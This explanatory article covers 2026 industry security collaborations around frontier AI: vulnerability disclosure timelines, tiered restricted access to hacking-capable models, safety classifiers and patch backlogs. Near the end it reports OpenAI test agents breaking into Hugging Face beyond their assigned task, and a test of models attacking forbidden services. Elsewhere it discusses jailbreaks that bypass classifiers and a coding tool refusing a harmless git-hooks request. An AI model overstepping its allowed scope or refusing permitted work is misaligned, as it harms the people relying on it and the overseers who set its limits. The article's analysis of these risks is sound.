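# Voluntary industry security collaborations around frontier AI and their relation to public oversight

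## AI that finds software flaws, and how flaws were handled before

In voluntary industry security collaborations around frontier AI, AI companies give selected defenders access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and work with software makers, banks and foundations to repair the flaws the models find. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known collaborations date from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI judged some of their models too dangerous to offer to everyone without restriction. Companies joined by choice, so it is an open question how far these collaborations can do work that other industries leave to regulators. Software makers and security researchers already had customs for handling flaws, most of them also voluntary.

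### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A flaw in wolfSSL that Anthropic reported in the spring of 2026 illustrates how these terms relate.

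wolfSSL is a cryptography library, a package of code that other programs use to secure their connections, and it runs on billions of devices. It is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code. Every open-source project depends on a maintainer, the person responsible for the project and its fixes. Often that person is a volunteer; wolfSSL has a company behind it. When a device opens a secure connection to a bank, it checks a certificate, a digitally signed document that vouches for the bank's identity. wolfSSL left out part of that check. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit with which an attacker could forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

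Anthropic reported the flaw to wolfSSL on 26 March, and wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Any such report needs triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is already known. A reported flaw confirmed as real is called a true positive. Those who know of the flaw keep it secret while a fix is being prepared, a period called an embargo. On 30 March wolfSSL reserved a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. It released the patch in version 5.9.1 on 8 April and published the catalogue entry the next day. In that entry, wolfSSL (2026) rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with finding it.

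Then the news had to reach users. On 13 April, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) urged them to update. The next day, Solar Designer (2026) shared the release notes on a public mailing list about open-source security, in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*. Anthropic published its technical analysis on 2 June.

The patch did not immediately protect many devices, because wolfSSL is built into routers, industrial controllers and household gadgets whose manufacturers must include the new version in their own updates. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warned that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix. The 13 days from report to patch were also quick compared with what followed elsewhere. By Anthropic's (2026) count, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to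 open-source maintainers by 2 November and knew of patches for 629.

### Ninety days, and why the number is falling

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the software's maker before publishing it. By convention, the finder publishes after about 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. In the wolfSSL case, the 90 days would have run out on 24 June. Because the patch came early, the 45-day period applied, and Anthropic published 55 days after the patch was released.

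Finders set these periods themselves, and in November 2026 two prominent ones shortened them within three days of each other. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, had allowed 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish 90 days after the report in all cases. That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Its separate seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using is unchanged.

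Both teams reason that an embargo now protects users for less time than it once did, because a flaw that one model can find, another can probably find too. Neither gives a rate of rediscovery, but the wolfSSL release contains a small piece of evidence that it happens. Solar Designer's notice credits two of the 21 catalogued flaws, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, to researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, and Anthropic lists the same two among its own findings, so the two groups apparently found them separately.

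Software makers whom Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden cut in the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also expected that makers would fix minor bugs with deadlines before worse bugs without them, and that some would give up on deadlines they could not meet. Silvanovich accepted enough of these concerns to phase the change in over more than a year. Project Zero has dropped the wait after a patch because it considers it a false sense of secrecy, while Anthropic still waits 30 days.

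### Why a finding serves both sides

Finding software flaws is dual-use work. A good report describes where the flaw is and how to trigger it, which is what a maintainer needs to write a patch and most of what an attacker needs to write an exploit. The defensive and offensive skills are also hard to separate. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to exploit software, and that general gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both exploiting and patching flaws.

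A software flaw does no harm until someone finds it, and is most dangerous between then and when users install the fix. Once one party has found it, others may too. Releasing a patch increases the risk for users who are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Silvanovich calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap", and advises software makers to assume that attackers need almost no time to turn a patch into an attack.

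Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until something crashes, are a hopeful precedent. When they first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would gain most, but fuzzing became a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to go the same way in the long run, but concede that attackers could have the advantage at first. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), head of the Linux Foundation, likewise calls the transition the most dangerous period. The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a skilled person must turn a fuzzer's crash into an exploit, whereas Mythos Preview often wrote the exploit as well.

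### What changed in 2026

In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code. The model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts when given vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same exercise.

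Anthropic made that result public on 7 April together with three examples, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for defenders, puts in plain terms:

- OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, often used for firewalls. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg is a library that countless programs use to play and convert video. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
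- The Linux kernel is the core of the software on most of the world's servers. The model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The three findings differ in severity. Carlini and colleagues say that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD flaw was subtle, since it needed two separate mistakes to coincide, but it only allowed a crash. The Linux result best shows what was new. A single kernel flaw usually gives an attacker one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of protected memory, and the system's other defences make that nearly useless. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two, three or four flaws so that each made it possible to exploit the next. It failed to break into the kernel remotely, even after several thousand scans.

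The cost of finding flaws matters as much as the skill to find them. A thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic chose these examples, and more than 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched at the time, so outsiders could examine very little. The findings they could examine held up. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for working patches. wolfSSL, which spends thousands of dollars a month on testing with Opus and other models, wrote that none of them had found what Mythos Preview did.

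### CyberGym scores from 2025 to now

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark commonly used to measure this progress. It contains 1,507 real, already patched flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the AI system receives a short description and the unpatched code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt counts only if the input crashes the old version but not the patched one, which shows that the system triggered the intended flaw.

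The best result in the 2025 paper *CyberGym* was 22.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5. A web summary of results for Claude models, also titled *CyberGym*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 51%. TechSpot reported that by April 2026 Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6% in June, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Microsoft reports in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that its own system beats Mythos, Gemini and GPT.

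The rise is too large to be measurement noise, but differences of a point or two near the top mean little. CyberGym mainly covers memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs, and the description given to the model removes much of the need to search. Old flaws may also appear in a model's training data, though Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of this in 2025. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless moved on to unknown flaws, which a model cannot have memorised, because Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on the existing tests.

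Harder tests have followed. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can find a flaw, prove it and patch it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's earlier ranges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the institute's hardest range yet.

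### Four things to pool

Companies that want to use such models for defence can pool access to a model, findings, repair work or money. A collaboration may provide a lot of one and little of another.

Access to a model lets a participant search its own software before attackers do. Its value fades as models anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones, which Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* takes about half a year. Sharing findings saves others from repeating a search, but each additional person who knows of an unfixed flaw makes a breach of the embargo more likely. Repair work requires people to triage reports and to write and test patches, and it has become the scarce resource. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Money can come as cash, which pays people, or as usage credits (free or prepaid use of a company's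 models), which pay for more scanning and AI-written patches but not for maintainers' time.

The main initiatives of 2026 combine these in different proportions:

- Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, gave 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations.
- OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of a wider programme called Daybreak that the company expanded in June, offers restricted models to vetted defenders; OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the latest on 5 November.
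- Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June with around 20 founding members, provides a shared response team for critical open-source projects, as the July issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported.
- The Defender Advantage Fund, which TNW (2026) covered on 21 August, offers $35 million in Anthropic credits for open-source security.

### Voluntary arrangements and public oversight

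All four arrangements are voluntary. A company may join, change or leave them without breaking a law, even if it signs contracts within them. The disclosure deadlines are also voluntary. Google and Anthropic changed theirs by announcement, and the maintainers who must now work faster had no vote, although Project Zero consulted the makers it reports to most often.

Public oversight is scrutiny by bodies that answer to the public and can obtain information or compel action, so the presence of a government agency is not enough. In the wolfSSL case, the Canadian centre encouraged users to update, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a note to the catalogue entry that it knew of no exploitation. The catalogue relies on US government funding, which looked uncertain in 2025. A proposed amendment would give it a permanent legal basis within CISA, according to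 the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). All of this is public support, and none of it obliged Anthropic to report the flaw or wolfSSL to fix it. By contrast, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours since 11 September 2026.

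## Who gets access to restricted models, and on what terms

Restricted access means offering a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users. Anthropic and OpenAI began 2026 with different designs. Anthropic invited organisations whose software it considered critical. OpenAI let people apply, checked who they were and added stricter levels as its models improved. By December both ran tiered programmes that took applications and reserved their least restricted access for a small group.

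### Project Glasswing from April to October

On 7 April, Anthropic named 11 launch partners that could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Anthropic covered early use with credits and set a later price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It did not plan to release the model generally, because it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

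The first members were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial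 Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Companies outside the list had two more limited options. Since April, Anthropic had run a separate Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted professionals its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, but not Mythos. In August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans gained access to Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic).

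### Three tiers since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include Mythos models, and Anthropic has since added the latest, Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. The terms below come from Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team is a group that simulates attacks on an organisation, with permission, to test its defences.

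| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
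| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security for organisations | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, controlled devices and networks, background checks | Also single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. From 15 December 2026, the tier will also require phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key that does not work on fake websites. It will no longer allow long-lived access keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model.

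Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their competence as well as their identity. An established testing firm can show a recent credit in the CVE catalogue or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

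Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. A newcomer must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. On 8 October it added a separate program for these operators, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a combination of models, on-site engineers and threat research.

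Some rules apply at every level of access. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. By default it keeps users' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Approval covers an organisation's own security work, and a firm needs further approval to serve clients. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

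### OpenAI's route from identity checks to Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, described the first version. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

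OpenAI then trained separate models for security work. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted professionals in April. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the model's successor. The Decoder described three resulting levels of access: the public model with standard restrictions, a middle level with relaxed filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration tests. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released the full version on 22 June.

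On 10 August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for scanning code, testing patches and analysing malware. Red also covers work such as proving that a new flaw is exploitable, and came with another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's measurements, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, Blue 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Even in Red, customers may not use the model to find weak points in live systems.

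Both tiers require approval and identity verification. Individual participants have also needed hardware security keys since 1 September, according to The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. The "Join Daybreak" link on OpenAI's November announcement leads to a form that still uses the old name, Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to give the rest access within weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that API requests must by default come from approved networks. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and offered more organisations and individual researchers early access to its general model, Astra, through Blue. It also gave defenders of critical infrastructure their own Red group.

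### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google took a similar approach when it launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, giving vetted defenders first access. Its Fairwind Program lets these defenders use the model without its cyber safeguards, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Google had previously emphasised a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly.

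Microsoft was a founding member of Glasswing and distributes Anthropic's models. Organisations approved for any of the three Claude tiers can use those models through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service. Microsoft also has its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it builds into a system called MDASH.

### How one model becomes two products

Developers restrict a model by training it to refuse some requests and by running safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those flagged as dangerous. Because a classifier is separate from the model, a developer can relax it for one customer without relaxing it for everyone else or training a second model.

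Anthropic built its June releases on this principle. It released Fable 5 with safety classifiers for the general public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, for vetted users. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Releases Guardrail-Free Mythos 5 to Security Researchers* described their simultaneous launch. A user's post on bubbles.town quotes Anthropic as writing that the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are identical except that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards. "Guardrail-free" is an exaggeration for the current programme because even Specialized Access retains some prohibitions, and Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in every tier.

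A test on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much depends on these settings. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 security tasks:

- For users outside the verification programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 tasks.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards at all.

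Changing the permissions therefore took the same model from useless to fully capable on these tasks. Removing safeguards made much less difference in OpenAI's figures. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, yet it completed only half a percentage point more of the advanced requests than the public version. Sol's own training probably still led it to refuse, which would explain why OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. The two companies used different tests, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

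Anthropic sells one model in two versions, so a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, could give a member of the public some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is. It also considers breadth, because some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. Researchers are invited to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

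### Why classifiers block harmless requests

A classifier can check what a user asks and what the model answers, but not what the user will do next. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or an attacker who has copied someone else's. Any rule the developer sets will misclassify some requests.

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in a thousand is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 attacks and 999 harmless requests. A missed attack may do far more harm than an interrupted day's work, so a developer has reason to accept this ratio, or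 a worse one, as a safety margin.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work and that the company is still trying to reduce false alarms for secure coding. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), the security researcher Helton described one such false alarm from April. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer records changes to code. The tool refused, citing Anthropic's usage policy. The classifier may have reacted because attackers can hide commands in such scripts.

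Defenders reported high refusal rates across several companies' models in August, according to Axios. Vetting users reduces refusals but does not eliminate them, and Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

### Reach, speed and fairness

Glasswing concentrated access where one repair could protect the most people, since fixing a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But with about 200 members, it left out nearly everyone who has to defend a network. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even at the low end of that range, Glasswing had reached roughly one in a thousand of them.

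An open application process can grow faster because the company does not have to find applicants. OpenAI had one from the start. With Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, an individual maintainer who passes the identity check can now realistically get a Mythos model. Delays have shifted to the higher tiers, where demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target and Specialized Access has no target.

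Small defenders also have more trouble getting the higher levels of access. Anthropic's route for small testing firms helps, but background checks and company-controlled devices are harder for a three-person firm to arrange than for a bank. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. This matters because a maintainer may doubt a reported flaw until someone demonstrates an exploit. The first Glasswing list also gave CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco a commercial advantage, since they sell security products and their smaller competitors had to wait for access.

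On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to defend civilian systems. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

Other countries still depend on US decisions. After a US export-control directive suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to the news list on its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An organisation abroad could pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access. A water company in a country with no member on the list gains little from the inclusion of NATO or ENISA.

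### The risk of misuse

Every approved user adds a person who could misuse the model and an account that a criminal could steal. Restricting access to a short list of known organisations limits both risks, but a single member may have thousands of employees. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 people limit the number of users within each organisation. If an organisation exceeds the cap in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

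Most of the conditions both companies impose guard against stolen accounts. Hardware keys defeat fake login pages, replacing access keys weekly limits how long a leaked key works, and restricting access to approved networks makes a stolen key harder to use from elsewhere. These measures don't stop a legitimate user who turns malicious, so the companies also rely on background checks, prohibited uses and monitoring. If an organisation is exempt from data retention, Anthropic has less to examine after any misuse.

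A security firm may build Claude into a defensive product with Anthropic's approval. As another safeguard, the product must prevent customers from directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Vetting people does not address the danger that a model exceeds its instructions. In July, agents in OpenAI's own test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. No outside customer was involved, and OpenAI has clarified that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easily hacked services that it must leave alone. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 5.51% of graded runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none once OpenAI added its usual safety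 instructions. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test, and 0.07% is still seven runs in ten thousand, when a security team may run a model many thousands of times.

### How long the head start lasted

The argument for restricting access to powerful models is that defenders who get them before attackers do can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. It holds only if the restricted model is better than what attackers can already use and the advantage lasts long enough for repairs to reach users.

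Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, doubted that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. But it finished first on the UK AI Security Institute's two earlier cyber ranges. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own Firefox exercise because the institute did not build the model. The ranges test attacks on networks, while Glasswing is mainly for finding flaws in source code. More relevant evidence for that task comes from wolfSSL, which reported that Mythos Preview found what the other models it used had missed. One library is a small sample, but both results suggest that Mythos Preview had a real lead in April.

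Anthropic's lead over other developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos, which describes its market position but doesn't measure its ability. A firmer date for the end of the lead is June, when GPT-5.5-Cyber overtook Mythos Preview on the CyberGym benchmark, about 11 weeks after Glasswing began.

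On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The first rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber, arrived much sooner, but it was also restricted, so it gave more defenders a strong model without giving the same one to attackers. The defenders' head start ends when attackers can freely use a comparable model. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for downloadable models would put that date in October or November 2026.

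Developers can renew defenders' advantage by giving them each new generation of models first. OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing, and released it in September. The gain from one generation to the next can be large. According to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study using GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with a six-month-old model would presumably miss many of these vulnerabilities.

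In the same campaign, GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, even though experts have inspected the browser for years. Defenders who use a head start to search their code only once will miss flaws that a later model can find. Finding flaws early also helps only if repairs keep pace. In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

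## From an AI finding to a fixed program

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them. Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer because nobody had yet checked them. Maintainers were also overloaded, which explains part of the gap.

### The steps between a scan and a patch

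The process that Anthropic described in May runs as follows:

1. The model scans a project's code and lists every suspected flaw, with its own estimate of the severity.
2. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, tries to reproduce the flaw.
3. If the flaw is real, the firm gives it a new severity rating, which may differ from the model's.
4. The reviewers look for an existing fix.
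5. They write a detailed report for the maintainer.
6. The maintainer assesses the report, then writes, tests and releases a patch.
7. The maintainer decides whether to publish an advisory, a notice that tells users about the flaw. Anthropic publishes its own details when the disclosure period ends.

The 23,019 items on the list are leads. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls them candidates and counts every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced. At the end of the process, "patched" means only that a fix exists in the project's code.

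Anthropic had reason to check findings so thoroughly, since a mistaken report may take a maintainer hours to disprove. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described maintainers whose inboxes were filling with vague or mistaken reports from autonomous AI agents, which can produce them with almost no effort.

Some maintainers nevertheless asked Anthropic to skip the review and send them findings immediately. By 22 May, it had sent 1,129 reports this way. The total for that date was 1,596 reports to 281 projects, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, posted to a public mailing list. About seven in ten reports had gone out without human review. By November, Anthropic was describing a maintainer's request as only one of the reasons for sending reports directly.

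### The numbers on 22 May

Anthropic gave the fullest figures for the findings that its model considered most serious.

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28.2% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 68.9% |
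| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | Not comparable |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% |

The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic reported directly and that only the model had rated high or critical. The remaining 355 or so come from the 1,094 serious flaws that people had confirmed, so roughly a third of those had been reported to a maintainer.

The longest queue was for human review. Of the findings the model rated high or critical, 4,450 had not been assessed by a human. Another 827 were ready to report but not yet sent, and 455 were with maintainers and had no known patch. Across all severities, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* put the number of candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed at 21,119.

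When people did assess the model's findings, they disagreed with it more often about severity than about whether a flaw existed. They rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings as false and accepted another 493 as real but of only medium or low severity. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would have treated many minor flaws as urgent.

### How Anthropic estimated 3,900 serious flaws

The 1,094 flaws confirmed as high or critical are 62.4% of the 1,752 that people assessed. Anthropic applied that percentage to everything the model had rated high or critical:

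0.624 × 6,202 ≈ 3,870

This is the source of its estimate that Mythos Preview had found "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in open-source code.

The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones. If the firms had drawn their 1,752 at random, the sampling error would rarely exceed about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic does not describe the sample as random, and its process prioritizes the most severe findings. If the firms began with the most severe or most convincing cases, a smaller share of the rest will prove serious. If that share were 31.2%, half the share among the assessed findings, the total would be about 2,480.

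The estimate also depends on what counts as "real". Anthropic's true positives include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Some of the 3,900 would therefore never lead to a new patch. But the estimate also excludes the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and the model may have underrated some of those. The figure is best read as a rough indication that there were thousands of serious flaws, which even the pessimistic version supports.

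### Why patches lagged

Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches in May. One was that most reports were recent and maintainers conventionally have 90 days to release a fix. That was reasonable at the time, but the 90 days had run out by 20 August for every report sent by 22 May. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches, a count that also covers later reports. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 reports sent by then would still have had no known patch. The true share may be a little lower, because Anthropic later found that some of its reports duplicated each other.

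Anthropic also misses some patches. A maintainer may fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to spot the change in the project's code. Nobody knows how many silent fixes there are. Anthropic's reported average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw also needs caution, because an average of completed repairs leaves out the flaws still waiting, which are likely to include the slowest.

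The third explanation was that maintainers already had too much to do. The curl project shows how quickly they became overloaded. curl transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, and a small team maintains it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that a team of seven was handling three or four security reports a week in September 2025. In October 2026, Stenberg's weekly note recorded about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the following days, about 20 times the earlier rate.

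According to Stenberg, reports of invented flaws in curl had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, but the high volume of good reports had become a problem. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that assessing an issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer to assess. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick, so for a project like curl, an AI-written patch saves time on the shorter part of the job.

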